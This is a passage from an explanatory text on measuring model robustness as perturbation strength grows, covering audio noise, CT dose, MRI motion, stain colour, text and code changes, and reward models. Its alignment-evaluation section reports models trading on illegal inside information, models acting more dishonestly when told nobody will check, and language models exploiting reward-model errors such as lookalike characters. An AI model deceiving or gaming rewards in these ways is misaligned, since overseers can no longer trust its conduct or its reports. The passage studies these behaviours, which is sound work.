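| 40 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| 20 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.10 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| −5 | 1.78 | 3.16 |

A recording with no added noise has an infinite signal-to-noise ratio, so no number of decibels can serve as the identity value. The tester can instead use the noise's amplitude, multiplying one fixed noise pattern by the strength s, as with noisy photographs. Setting s = 0 then returns the original. If the pattern is as loud as the speech, s = 1 is 0 dB and s = 0.1 is 20 dB, so all ratios above 20 dB fall within the first tenth of the axis. A tester who cares about faint noise can plot the curve in decibels and show the untouched recording as a separate point.

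The signal-to-noise ratio is usually based on the average power of the whole recording, including pauses. If a speaker is silent half the time, the power during speech is twice the average, so a nominal 10 dB is 13 dB while the person talks. Two recordings with the same nominal ratio can therefore differ in difficulty.

Adding noise also makes a recording louder. *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models* (2026) corrects this by turning each altered clip down to its original loudness. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 0 dB, the speech and noise are both multiplied by about 0.71, so the ratio between them doesn't change.

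### Echo, speed and pitch

*Speech Robust Bench* (Shah, Solans and colleagues, 2024) contains 114 kinds and degrees of difficulty for speech recognisers. The table lists some of its settings and the identity value of each family.

| Transformation | Four severity levels | Identity value |
|---|---|---|
| Noise, music or a second voice | 30, 20, 10, 0 dB | infinite ratio |
| Echo | delay of 125, 250, 500, 1,000 ms | echo volume 0 |
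| Reverberation | 0.27, 0.58, 0.99, 1.33 s | 0 s |
| Faster playback | 1.25, 1.5, 1.75, 2 times | 1 time |
| Slower playback | 0.875, 0.75, 0.625, 0.5 times | 1 time |
| Higher or lower pitch | 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1 octave | 0 octaves |

The range for environmental noise is 10 to 40 dB in the paper's main text but 0 to 30 dB in its list of settings. Reverberation is the blur of overlapping echoes in a room, measured by the time a sound takes to fade by 60 dB.

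A single echo adds a delayed copy of the sound:

y(t) = x(t) + b · x(t − d),

where d is the delay and b the volume of the copy. The benchmark fixes the volume and varies the delay, but a delay of zero doesn't remove the echo. It lays the copy exactly over the speech and makes the recording louder. Nor does a longer delay mean more damage. Software estimates of lost sound quality in the same paper fall slightly, from 54.1 at 125 milliseconds to 50.6 at 1,000, while those for white noise rise from 52.4 to 100.9 across its four levels. The volume b makes a better strength, because b = 0 leaves the recording unchanged and a larger b always means a louder echo.

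Playback speed is a multiplier, so a tester can write it as 2ᵏ, with k = 0 for normal speed, k = 1 for double and k = −1 for half. Faster playback also raises the pitch, by an octave at double speed. If a recogniser fails on sped-up audio, the cause may be the faster tempo or the higher pitch. A tester can separate the two by changing tempo at constant pitch, and pitch at constant tempo.

None of these changes alters what the person said, so the correct transcript stays the same as long as the words are audible. The exception is adding a second voice, because at 0 dB both speakers are equally loud and loudness alone does not determine whose words the recogniser should transcribe.

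### Recognisers whose curves cross

The usual score for a recogniser is the *word error rate*:

WER = (wrong words + missing words + extra words) / (number of words spoken).

OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper provided an early example of why the whole curve matters. In *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2022) trained it on 680,000 hours of audio and compared it with 14 other models on LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook recordings. Twelve of the other models had been trained on LibriSpeech and two on a mixture that included it. The researchers added either white noise or the sound of a crowded pub to the recordings.

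At a signal-to-noise ratio of 40 dB, many of the 14 models made fewer errors than Whisper, but with pub noise at ratios below 10 dB, all of them made more. A tester using only 40 dB would therefore have picked a different best model than one using only 5 dB. Training on LibriSpeech helps explain why many of the models did better than Whisper in near-silence, but it didn't prevent them from doing worse in heavy noise.

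Shah and colleagues compared speech recognisers under several kinds of change, including noise. The first column of figures below gives the error rate on clean English speech, in per cent. The other columns give the increase in that rate under each kind of change, divided by the estimated loss of sound quality.

| Model | Clean | Environmental noise | White noise | Echo and reverberation | Special effects, including speed and pitch |
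|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parakeet RNN-T 1.1B | 5.9 | 4.2 | 1.6 | 11.8 | 6.4 |
| Canary-1B | 6.0 | 4.4 | 2.7 | 15.3 | 15.0 |
| Whisper large-v2 | 8.0 | 3.1 | 2.9 | 4.5 | 2.8 |
| wav2vec 2.0 large | 9.7 | 19.0 | 26.0 | 37.3 | 24.1 |

Canary-1B led a public ranking of speech recognisers at the time, and Whisper large-v2 was tenth. The two performed similarly under noise, but Canary was far more sensitive to echo, the acoustics of real rooms, and changes in speed and pitch.

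The adjusted figures are not percentage points; in one case, the adjustment turned a rise of 205 points into 700. The adjustment is also doubtful for pitch, since one of the two quality estimates it uses is almost the same for a quarter of an octave (85.7) as for a full octave (86.3). The unadjusted rise at each level would be easier to interpret.

Newer recognisers cope with much more noise. *Canary-1B-v2 & Parakeet-TDT-0.6B-v3* (2025) gives these word error rates, in per cent, for LibriSpeech recordings with added music and noise:

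| SNR (dB) | Parakeet | Canary |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.92 | 2.18 |
| 50 | 1.92 | 2.16 |
| 25 | 1.96 | 2.01 |
| 10 | 2.15 | 2.29 |
| 5 | 2.62 | 2.80 |
| 0 | 4.82 | 5.08 |
| −5 | 12.21 | 19.38 |

Both curves are almost flat down to 10 dB. The models are only 0.26 points apart at 0 dB, where *Speech Robust Bench* stops, but 7.17 points apart at −5 dB. A range that was hard for older models can end just before newer ones begin to differ.

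Canary made slightly fewer errors at 25 dB than at 100 dB. The developers suggest that it benefits from a little noise because its training recordings contained some. The gain is about one word in 600, so confirming it would require tests with several different noise patterns. *When De-noising Hurts* (2025) also found very small gains from faint noise for some models on medical speech, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

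Among newer systems, the one that is more accurate on clean speech can still be less accurate in noise. In *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (2026), a Gemini model that takes audio directly correctly classified the sentiment of 90.4 per cent of clean spoken sentences, two points more than a system that transcribes with Whisper and passes the text to a language model. With a babble of voices at 0 dB, Gemini's accuracy fell to 80.2 per cent, while the Whisper system's fell only to 85.8.

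Reverberation also remains a problem for small models. In *Whisper-RIR-Mega* (2026), it raised the word error rates of five Whisper models by 2.31 to 15.50 points, and the largest model had the smallest increase.

### When the recogniser hears better than people

For photographs, a tester can end the range where people stop recognising the object, but the best speech recognisers work beyond the equivalent point for speech. In *Too Good to Be True*, de Oliveira, Peer and Gerkmann (2026) asked 20 people to transcribe recordings with noise between −2.5 and 10 dB. Participants could pause and replay them. The table shows word accuracy (100 per cent minus the word error rate).

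| | Clean | Noisy |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.1 | 85.6 |
| Parakeet TDT v2 | 97.0 | 95.0 |
| Whisper large-v3 Turbo | 98.1 | 94.1 |
| wav2vec 2.0 large | 96.1 | 70.2 |
| QuartzNet | 94.6 | 58.2 |

The figure for people on noisy speech comes from 60 transcripts and combines all noise levels, so it doesn't show at which level they began to fail. Their score on clean speech suggests that noise didn't cause all of their errors. Even so, people lost 9.5 points, while Parakeet lost only 2.

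Testing can continue past the noise level at which listeners fail, because the correct transcript is still known from the clean recording. These higher noise levels separate the best models. A tester can mark the human limit on the curve, then count errors at lower noise levels as faults and correct transcripts at higher ones as a bonus.

Some of that bonus may come from guessing words from context. Whisper and Parakeet have learned which words tend to follow one another, so they can fill in a word that noise has covered. This works for "a cup of tea" but not for "nine milligrams", where "five" would fit just as well as "nine". Testing them on sentences with random numbers would show how much a recogniser gets from the audio.

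Very heavy noise makes the word error rate misleading. In *ASR Under Noise* (2025), a small Whisper model trained on clean Javanese speech had an error rate of 60.4 per cent on clean recordings, 148.9 per cent at −10 dB and 121.8 per cent at −20 dB. A recogniser that wrote nothing would score 100 per cent, so any higher rate involves extra words. The rate may have been lower at −20 dB than at −10 dB because the model added fewer extra words, rather than because it recognised more speech.

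A single runaway transcript can also distort an average. de Oliveira and colleagues saw Whisper repeat itself so much that its word accuracy fell to −2,061 per cent, an error rate of 2,161 per cent. If one recording in a hundred had that error rate and the rest had a rate of 5 per cent, the average would be almost 27 per cent. They counted any negative accuracy as zero. Reporting the number of runaway transcripts separately would keep this serious fault visible.

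### X-ray dose

Computed tomography (CT) builds cross-sections of the body from X-rays sent through it at many angles. A detector counts the photons that get through, and a count of N photons fluctuates by about √N. Cutting the dose to a quarter therefore doubles the noise relative to the signal. In general, the variance of the noise is inversely proportional to the dose.

Li, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing the Radiation Dose to Measurement Accuracy Relationship across Multiple Metrics*, used this rule to make graded versions of 50 chest scans. Each scan came with a simulated copy at 10 per cent of the dose. Subtracting the full-dose picture from the copy leaves only the noise, which the researchers then added back in different amounts:

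picture at dose D = full-dose picture + a · noise picture, with a = √( (1/D − 1) / (1/0.1 − 1) ).

| Dose D (% of full dose) | Multiplier a | Total noise (full dose = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 50 | 0.33 | 1.4 |
| 25 | 0.58 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 3.2 |
| 3 | 1.90 | 5.8 |
| 1 | 3.32 | 10.0 |

At full dose, a is 0, so the formula returns the original scan. The noise pattern stays the same at every dose, as a test curve requires. It also has the texture of CT noise, unlike noise generated independently for each pixel.

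The rule becomes less accurate at very low doses because the detector's electronics also add noise. *Efficient Noise Context-Aware Representation for Low-Dose CT Denoising* (2026) simulates both photon noise and electronic noise in the detector readings, with 500,000 photons per ray at normal dose and an electronic variance of 4. Suppose one photon in 1,000 passes through the chest. At normal dose, the detector counts 500 photons on average, and electronic noise raises the variance from 500 to 504. At 1 per cent of that dose, it counts 5 photons on average, and electronic noise raises the variance from 5 to 9.

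In the chest study, a Stanford team ran programs that check each scan for six conditions. The team counted an answer as right if it matched the program's answer at full dose. A scan at 25 per cent of the full dose is typical of lung cancer screening, and 3 per cent is close to the dose of an ordinary chest X-ray.

| Condition | What the program measures | Dose (%) | Accuracy (%) | After correction (%) |
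|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fatty liver | average brightness of the liver | 3 | 88 | 96 |
| Muscle loss | average brightness of the back muscles | 3 | 84 | 90 |
| Enlarged heart | volume of the heart | 3 | 94 | – |
| Emphysema | share of very dark points in the lungs | 25 | 58 | 92 |
| Osteoporosis | brightness inside one vertebra | 25 | 98 | – |
| Coronary calcium | calcium in the heart's arteries | 25 | 96 | – |

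The same scan can therefore be good enough for one diagnosis and too noisy for another. Averaging brightness over a whole liver cancels most of the noise, but the emphysema program counts the points darker than −950 on the CT brightness scale, where air is −1,000 and water is 0. Suppose healthy lung has an average brightness of −860 and noise with a standard deviation of 30, so that 0.1 per cent of the points fall below −950. At a quarter of the dose, the standard deviation doubles to 60 and 6.7 per cent fall below −950, although the average hasn't changed. This fits the study's finding that most emphysema errors were false alarms.

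The correction shifts the brightness of each organ by the average difference between low-dose and full-dose scans. The researchers calculated this shift from the same 50 scans on which they tested it, so the corrected figures may be optimistic. The sample is also small, so each scan counts for 2 percentage points, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for the figure of 58 per cent is 43 to 72.

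The study measures consistency, so a program that makes the same mistake at full dose and at 3 per cent counts as right. Only a radiologist or a separate medical test can establish whether the diagnosis is correct. To find out how far the dose can fall before a scan becomes unreadable, radiologists would have to judge scans at mixed doses without knowing the dose of each. Their limit may differ from the program's, because a person cannot average thousands of points by eye.

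The team also compared real scans of 22 people, each scanned at both low doses in one session. The measurements agreed closely, except for coronary calcium. The second scan also used a different X-ray voltage and a tin filter, so the comparison tests a realistic change of settings rather than dose alone.

### Movement during a magnetic resonance scan

Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) often takes minutes, and patients sometimes move during the scan. The scanner measures the picture as a set of wave patterns, from coarse to fine, a few at a time. If the patient shifts halfway through, the later waves no longer line up with the earlier ones, so the picture is blurred and contains faint copies called *ghosts*.

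The strength of this family is the distance m that the patient moved, in millimetres. For a simple sideways shift, a simulation multiplies every later measurement by

e^(−2πi · k · m),

where k is the number of waves per millimetre. At m = 0 the factor is 1 and nothing changes. A shift of 2 millimetres moves a wave 4 millimetres long by half its length, which swaps its peaks and troughs, but hardly affects a wave 100 millimetres long. Fine detail therefore suffers first.

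The timing of the movement matters as much as the distance, but it is a poor measure of the transformation's strength. If the patient moves before the first measurement, all the waves are still consistent with each other, and the picture is shifted but sharp. If the tester raised the affected share of the scan from 0 to 100 per cent, the picture would therefore be clear at both ends. The tester should fix the moment of the movement and vary the distance.

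*Any-to-All MRI Synthesis* (2026) applies movement at levels labelled minor, moderate and severe. These labels are enough to compare models on the same images, but a hospital that knows how far its patients move needs each level in millimetres to find the result that applies to it.

Whether radiologists judge a scan to be still readable depends on what they need to see. Ghost images that leave a large tumour obvious may hide a small one, and tracing a tumour's exact outline is harder still. *Reliability analysis for BraTS-GoAT segmentation* (2026) adds noise, blur and uneven brightness to 271 brain scans and keeps the original tumour outline as the right answer. This works because none of these changes moves the tumour. If the patient shifts by 2 millimetres halfway through the scan, the tumour has two positions, and a model could lose points for outlining either one.

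### Stain colour

Pathologists dye thin slices of tissue before viewing them under a microscope. The most common dyes are haematoxylin, which turns cell nuclei blue-purple, and eosin, which turns most other tissue pink. Laboratories use different amounts of dye, so the same tissue can look pale in one hospital and dark in another.

The natural measure of strength is the amount of each dye relative to the original slide, so a factor of 1 leaves the image unchanged. Each layer of dye absorbs a fixed proportion of the light that reaches it, so if a spot lets through half the red light, twice as much dye would let through a quarter. A program can estimate how much of each dye is at every point, multiply the amount of one dye by the chosen factor, and recompute the colour. Bare glass stays white because it contains no dye.

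*MedFM-Robust* (2026) instead varies hue, saturation and brightness, and *RobustMedSAM* (2026) uses random colour changes. Both methods are easier to apply, but they may produce some colours that never occur on a real slide. Changing the hue shifts the blue and the pink together, whereas a laboratory that uses too much eosin strengthens only the pink.

A pathologist has to decide how far the colours can change without changing the diagnosis. With the two common dyes, the diagnosis depends mainly on the shape and arrangement of cells, so it stays the same as long as the nuclei stand out. With other stains, the diagnosis depends on the colour itself. In one common breast cancer test, pathologists grade a protein called HER2 partly by how dark its brown stain is, so darkening the brown can change the correct grade, just as rotating a 6 can produce a 9.

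No general measure of similarity can replace this judgement. *MedFM-Robust* sets its five severity levels with SSIM, the measure of local structure used in the search for damaging combinations. Similarity is 0.90 to 0.98 at level 1 and 0.50 to 0.59 at level 5. A round lung nodule 10 pixels wide takes up about 0.03 per cent of a 512 by 512 picture, so erasing it would barely lower the similarity, even though the diagnosis depends on it. Shifting the whole scan by a few pixels could lower the similarity a great deal without affecting the diagnosis.

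### An unchanged recording is not a perfect one

At zero strength the tester adds nothing, but the recording or scan still contains any noise or movement it already had. In speech, the powers of the added and existing noise sum, so when a tester adds noise at 20 dB, the total noise power is the power of that noise plus the power of the noise already in the recording.

| Noise already in the recording | Actual ratio after adding noise at 20 dB |
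|---|---|
| none | 20 dB |
| 30 dB | 19.6 dB |
| 10 dB | 9.6 dB |

For the last recording, the label "20 dB" is wrong by more than 10 dB, and the added noise makes almost no difference, so testers can learn little about the recogniser from a flat curve there. This is one reason they start from professional recordings such as audiobooks.

The total noise variance at dose D is 1/D times that of the full-dose scan, and the "− 1" in the dose formula subtracts the variance already in the scan. A scan without this noise would need an infinite dose, which corresponds to the infinite ratio for speech. "Full dose" means whatever dose the hospital used, so a scan at 25 per cent of one hospital's dose can be noisier than a scan at 25 per cent of another's.

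Simulated movement can even cancel real movement. If a patient moved 2 millimetres to the right halfway through the scan, a simulated shift of 2 millimetres to the left at the same moment makes the picture sharper. The best picture is then one with some simulated movement, and the model's accuracy may rise at first as the simulated shift increases. Similarly, adding dye to a slide that the laboratory stained too weakly can make it easier to read.

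Cleaning the recording first leaves traces of the cleaning program, so it doesn't solve the problem. In the listening test, de Oliveira and colleagues ran the noisy speech through five noise-removal programs. People understood less after every one. Their word accuracy was at most 81.2 per cent, compared with 85.6 per cent for the untreated speech. It is safer to start from the original, estimate how much noise or movement it already contains, and report that figure next to the curve.

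## Text and program code: changes made in whole steps

The strength of a change to text or code is a count or a share, such as the share of words with a typing error or the share of a program's variables that are renamed. This is because each word or variable is either changed or not, whereas noise in a recording can grow by an arbitrarily small amount. The identity value is zero, since making no changes returns the original exactly.

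A transformation that changes whole words can have eleven strengths on a ten-word sentence, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. On a five-word sentence it can have only six, so a tester who wants errors in 30 per cent of the words must choose between one word (20 per cent) and two (40 per cent).

To trace a curve, the tester can shuffle a list of the text's words once, then misspell the first word on the list wherever it stands in the text, then the first two, and so on. Each version then contains all the errors of the one before, as a fixed noise pattern grows stronger along a curve. As with noise, it is best to average the curves from several shuffles, because an error in "not" may matter more than one in "the".

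### One letter can reverse a sentence

A common measure of change in text is the *edit distance*, the smallest number of single-letter additions, deletions or replacements needed to turn one text into another.

| Sentence | Edit distance | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| The drug is now safe for children. | 0 | original |
| The drug is now safr for children. | 1 | same |
| The drug is not safe for children. | 1 | reversed |
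| Children can now take the drug safely. | more than 15 | same |

The typing error and the reversal require the same number of edits to the original, and the harmless paraphrase requires many more. No limit on the number of edits can therefore separate changes that preserve the label from changes that don't, so a tester has to check the changed sentences directly.

Paraphrases have no natural scale. Counting the times a sentence is translated into Spanish and back gives uneven steps, since one round may change nothing and the next may lose the meaning. Researchers could also order paraphrases by their computed similarity to the original, as they have done with photographic backgrounds. But two sentences that differ only in having "now" or "not" share all their other words, so they may score as more similar than a sentence and its paraphrase.

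### Reward models that change their ranking

A *reward model* scores the answers of a language model. Developers use the scores in training, so a language model learns to write whatever scores well, including answers that exploit the reward model's mistakes. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, tested ten leading reward models with 28 transformations of three kinds:

- fixed templates, such as ten quotation marks at each end of the text
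- imitations of everyday variation, such as typing errors, paraphrases and speech-recognition mistakes
- changes for particular subjects, such as new variable names in program code

Each test item consists of a prompt, a better answer and a worse one. The *ranking accuracy* is the share of items for which the model scores the better answer higher, so guessing gives 50 per cent. The researchers compared rankings because some changes justify a different score. Stray quotation marks make an answer slightly worse, but if both answers have them, the model should still score the better one higher.

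The table shows ranking accuracy in per cent, before and after each change, for three models from the developer Skywork.

| Change | Reward 8B | Reward 27B | Critic 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One word deleted | 91 → 89 | 83 → 79 | 92 → 90 |
| Two neighbouring letters swapped in half the words | 91 → 84 | 83 → 66 | 92 → 88 |
| Paraphrase | 91 → 75 | 83 → 68 | 92 → 82 |
| Look-alike characters | 90 → 59 | 83 → 63 | 92 → 59 |
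| Maths answers in each other's format | 95 → 73 | 91 → 71 | 97 → 83 |
| "bad" after every line of both programs | 93 → 93 | 80 → 60 | 99 → 99 |
| "bad" after every line of the better program, "good" after every line of the worse | 93 → 22 | 80 → 39 | 99 → 42 |

The clearest failure was on look-alike characters. A reader can't tell a Cyrillic "е" from a Latin "e", yet the accuracy of two models fell to 59 per cent. The comments "good" and "bad" don't affect what a program does, but they lowered all three models' accuracy to well below 50 per cent, so the models chose the worse program more often than not.

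Answer formatting explains the maths result. In the original collection, every right answer is in a box and every wrong one is under the heading "Answer", so a model can rank the pair by format alone. Swapping the formats removes this help. The 8B model still ranked 73 per cent of the pairs correctly after the swap, so it relied only partly on format.

The drop for paraphrases is harder to interpret because a language model wrote them, and it may have improved a clumsy answer or lost a detail that made the other answer better. The researchers checked only a small number by hand, so part of the 10 to 16 point drop may not be due to reward model errors.

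Of the seven models that output a score directly, the most accurate one on the original texts also lost its lead under 18 of the 28 transformations. Even when the ranking of answers stays the same, changes in their scores can affect training. If the scores of two answers fall from 0.9 and 0.8 to 0.5 and 0.4, the better answer still ranks higher, but a language model in training receives a much lower reward for the same content. Wu and colleagues found large shifts of this kind under transformations that barely affected accuracy.

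The benchmark applies each kind of typing error at only one strength, 50 per cent of words for swapped letters and 30 per cent for the other kinds. It therefore gives one point on each response curve. Repeating the test at 10, 20 and 40 per cent would show whether the 27B model fails gradually or after the first few errors.

### Training on paraphrases

The proposed remedy trains the reward model to give an answer and its paraphrase similar scores. For a prompt x, an answer y with the correct score s, and a paraphrase y′, the training minimises

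( R(x, y) − s )² + α · ( R(x, y) − R(x, y′) )²,

where R is the model's score. The first term rewards correct scores and the second penalises any difference between the two versions. The researchers set α to 10. They compared the result with a standard model, in per cent of pairs ranked correctly:

| Questions | Original text: standard → retrained | Changed text: standard → retrained |
|---|---|---|
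| Ordinary conversation | 93.6 → 90.5 | 78.3 → 82.6 |
| Difficult conversation | 70.6 → 66.4 | 54.1 → 57.7 |
| Safety | 84.6 → 78.9 | 75.3 → 73.1 |
| Code and maths | 86.6 → 84.9 | 65.9 → 69.1 |

For ordinary conversation, retraining shrank the gap between results on original and changed text from 15.3 to 7.9 points. Better results on changed text account for 4.3 points of this reduction, and worse results on original text account for the other 3.1. On safety questions, the gap also shrank, but the retrained model was less accurate on both original and changed text.

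Paraphrases were the only change in the training data, but the training carried over to other transformations. On difficult conversations, the average drop under all the others shrank from 17.1 to 8.9 points, while the drop under paraphrases barely changed (6.6 to 6.4). This is encouraging for the method, but it is odd that the training helped so little with paraphrases.

The researchers then used each reward model to pick the best of 64 answers from a language model. The retrained model's picks won up to 59 per cent of comparisons. The judge was the same language model that had written the training paraphrases, so a test with human judges would be more convincing.

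### From spelling to dialect

Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues (2025), in *FLUKE*, organise their changes by level of language. There are 17 tests, and each makes a small change of one type:

| Level | Original | Changed |
|---|---|---|
| Spelling | fantastic | fantstic |
| Word structure | new | brand-new |
| Sentence structure | Billy beat Tommy | Tommy was beaten by Billy |
| Meaning | They were afraid of the robots | They were seldom afraid of the robots |
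| Dialect | He would not say no | He dun wan say no |

The levels form a sensible list, but they don't measure strength, because there is no basis for calling a change of dialect three times as strong as a change of spelling.

GPT-4o wrote the changed texts. A program discarded those with a larger edit distance than expected, so that a result would reflect only one feature of language. Four people then checked each remaining item for the classification tasks in two stages. They first judged whether the text contained the intended change and still read fluently, and for most tests they kept 70 to 90 per cent of the items. They then chose the right answer without seeing the original answer. The researchers dropped items on which people were unsure and updated the right answer where it had changed.

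This last step lets the benchmark include negation. When "not" reverses a film review, the correct label changes from positive to negative, and a good model has to follow. The score therefore compares right and wrong answers, not the answers themselves:

U = 100 × (number of items where the model is right on one version only) / (number of items).

U also counts items that the model gets right only after the change. If ten of 100 items go from right to wrong and eight go from wrong to right, U is 18, but accuracy, the measure in *reWordBench*, falls by only two points.

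The researchers tested eight models on six tasks with about 100 items per test. The table shows the average U of the five large language models on four of the tasks.

| Task | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 | Llama 3.1 | GPT-5 | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding names in a text | 7.5 | 6.7 | 6.4 | 9.3 | 13.0 |
| Working out whom a pronoun refers to | 12.7 | 9.7 | 10.7 | 7.7 | 10.5 |
| School mathematics | 2.9 | 2.7 | 5.5 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
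| Following instructions | 10.8 | 8.3 | 12.2 | 8.8 | 12.3 |

The reasoning models GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1, which work through a problem before answering, were the steadiest at mathematics and the least steady at finding names. The averages also hide large differences between tests. For GPT-4o, changing active sentences to passive gave a U of 26.3 on pronouns but only 2.0 on mathematics. Replacing names with ones from regions such as Central Asia or Oceania had the largest effect on finding names, mostly because the new names were easier to find.

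Negation was a problem on most tasks. In mathematics, U was 15 for GPT-4o and 7 for GPT-5, and in following instructions it was between 22 and 24 for all five models. Otmakhova and colleagues suggest that the models had memorised the well-known mathematics problems and overlooked the changed condition. Negation remained a problem in larger models. From the Llama version with 8 billion parameters to the one with 405 billion, U in mathematics fell from 10 to 2 for spelling errors, but only from 22 to 18 for negation.

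Natural changes in wording hurt model performance more on average than spelling errors and other corruptions did, so a tester who only scrambles letters will miss many failures.

The small values need more care, because a language model can give different answers to the same question on different occasions. If this changes whether it is right on 3 per cent of items, U will be about 3 even when nobody changes the text. Running the model twice on the original text and computing U between the two runs would show how much of the score comes from chance.

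### Rewording the prompts of alignment evaluations

An *alignment evaluation* tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend, for example whether it stays honest under pressure. The result depends on the particular wording of the prompt. In an experiment Scheurer and co-authors published in 2024, a model acted as a trader who could use illegal inside information, and the rate of violations varied with the pressure on it and the risk of being caught. *Minor Wording Changes Produce Major Shifts in AI Behavior*, by aithos, reports that small changes of wording are enough to change the outcome of this scenario, even if the circumstances stay the same.

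In 2026, a small team spent five days testing how far this holds for 14 models, using three evaluations that measured honesty, attempts to persuade the user, and *sycophancy* (telling users what they want to hear). GPT-4o-mini wrote 26 variations of each starting prompt, some of them at several strengths. The team expected more capable models to be less affected, and typing errors and formatting changes to matter less than changes of tone or framing.

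As a control, they ran the original prompt 20 times per model to measure how much behaviour varies when the wording stays the same. They ran each variation four times. The data supported neither expectation, and most effects differed across models and evaluations.

The design had little chance of detecting small effects. In the honesty and persuasion tests, another model gave each reply a yes-or-no judgment. If a model is dishonest half the time, an estimate from four runs has a standard error of 25 percentage points, and one from 20 runs has a standard error of 11. The design also used only seven starting prompts, and many scores were already close to the minimum or maximum.

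In the sycophancy test, nearly all models' behaviour changed more when the team reworded the prompt than when they repeated it, so wording had some effect. Presenting the request as hypothetical consistently increased sycophancy, especially in the less capable models, although a few weak Llama models account for much of that trend. With 26 variations and three evaluations, about four of the 78 combinations would look significant at the 5 per cent level by chance, so this effect needs to be replicated. A hypothetical question is also arguably a different question, which a model may have good reason to answer differently.

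Other checks found that rewording had little effect. In *ManagerBench* (2025), a benchmark of how models weigh safety against an organisation's goals, paraphrasing the goal, which is only one part of each prompt, changed the scores of four models by at most 5 points. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) tested models on 262 reworded scenarios and found that its results held, but states that other rewordings could still have an effect.

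A rewording baseline helps a tester decide whether an effect comes from the circumstances of a scenario or from its wording. Suppose a model is dishonest in 20 per cent of runs, and in 30 per cent when the prompt adds that nobody will check its work. If repeating the test with the original prompt gives rates between 18 and 22 per cent, the added sentence seems to matter. But if eight harmless rewordings of the original give rates between 12 and 31 per cent, the change in wording alone could explain the increase.

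The remedy is to run all eight wordings with and without the added sentence. If dishonesty rises in all eight pairs, the sentence probably matters, even if the wordings differ widely. If it rises in four and falls in four, the original result was probably due to phrasing. The average over the eight is also a better summary than the result from any single prompt. *Who Sees the Risk?* (2025) cites earlier work in which averaging over paraphrases gave steadier scores and different kinds of paraphrase had different effects.

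### Renaming variables in a program

In program code, the wording can change without changing the meaning at all. A variable's name only links the places where the program uses the same value, so a programmer can change `total = price + tax` to `a = b + c` without affecting the result, as long as each name is replaced everywhere. The new names must not clash with existing ones. Renaming `tax` to `price`, for example, would give `price + price`, which is a different calculation. Names that outside code relies on, such as those of library functions, must stay the same.

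The share of variables renamed is a natural measure of the transformation's strength, with 0 for the original program. But the choice of new name also matters. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) replaces the most frequently used variable with a name suggested by a language model, with "VAR_0", or with a random string of letters and digits. *HEJ-Robust* (2026), a benchmark for program repair, uses only names that a developer might plausibly choose, so that failures can't be attributed to strange names. These kinds of name have no obvious order of strength, because a new name can be uninformative, like "VAR_0", or misleading, like "tax" for a price.

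In *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026) asked 14 models to predict the output of small Python programs. They renamed all the variables, using names that were common in popular projects but unlikely to fit the context, then ran each program to confirm that its output had not changed. In separate tests, they restructured the code (for example by turning one kind of loop into another), changed the inputs, or added instructions to consider data types and errors. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions.

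| Test | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 Nano |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original benchmark | 99.2 | 99.2 | 97.2 |
| New variable names | 75.8 | 98.4 | 93.9 |
| Restructured code | 76.4 | 95.8 | 87.9 |
| New inputs | 79.6 | 99.4 | 96.6 |
| Original programs and inputs, new instructions | 76.2 | 99.4 | 97.1 |

(The last two rows cover 684 of the programs, on which the original scores were almost the same.)

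GPT-5.2's accuracy fell to between 76 and 80 per cent whatever the researchers changed, even when they left the program alone, so the model probably doesn't depend on meaningful variable names. A tester who had only renamed the variables would have concluded that it does. Its 99 per cent seems to depend on the exact form of the published benchmark. The model may have seen the benchmark in training, but these results can't confirm that. Spiess and colleagues used each model's default settings, and other settings might give different results.

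Gemini 3 Pro lost less than one point after the renaming, so the task does not require meaningful names. The eleven smaller open models lost between 1 and 7 points. Earlier evidence on code models is similarly mixed. *Do LMs Know What Variables Do?* (2026) cites one study in which new names made models write worse code and another in which models still predicted missing code well.

Changing the names in a program can preserve its behaviour and still change the right answer to a question about it. In *Bridging Code Graphs and Large Language Models for Better Code Understanding* (2025), the researchers replaced names such as "get_price" with random ones such as "fn_abc", then had models summarise the programs. The score of one model with 7 billion parameters fell by 15.2 per cent. But a name like "get_price" tells the reader what the function is for, so a person would probably write a worse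 summary without it too. Predicting a program's output doesn't have this problem, because the output doesn't depend on the names.

### Checking that the right answer has not changed

A tester can ask people whether a change preserved the right answer, ask another model, or run the program.

People are the best judges of meaning in ordinary text, because that meaning is what readers take from it. They can also notice when a question has become ambiguous. But they are slow, and *FLUKE* needed four people per item. They are less suited to judging code, because a small change in a long program is easy to overlook.

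A model can check thousands of paraphrases quickly, but it may miss the same details as the model that wrote them. The annotators' rejections in *FLUKE* show that a capable model often fails to make a simple change correctly. Computed similarity is an even weaker check. *reWordBench* accepts some of its automatic changes if their similarity to the original is at least 0.7, but a change from "now" to "not" could still pass.

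Having people review a small sample makes such checks more trustworthy. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* inspected 50 of its 262 rewordings and found no change of meaning. If the 50 were picked at random, up to about 6 per cent of the rewordings, or roughly 15 prompts, could still be faulty. That error rate is acceptable if the measured effect is 20 points, but not if it is 3.

Running the code is the most reliable check, since it compares actual outputs and requires no judgment about meaning, but it covers only the inputs the tester tries. Changing `x + y` to `y + x` makes no difference when x and y are numbers, but if they are the text "sun" and "flower", the result changes from "sunflower" to "flowersun". A tester who ran the program only with numbers would accept the change. The inputs should therefore include every type of data the program accepts, as well as unusual cases such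 as an empty list.
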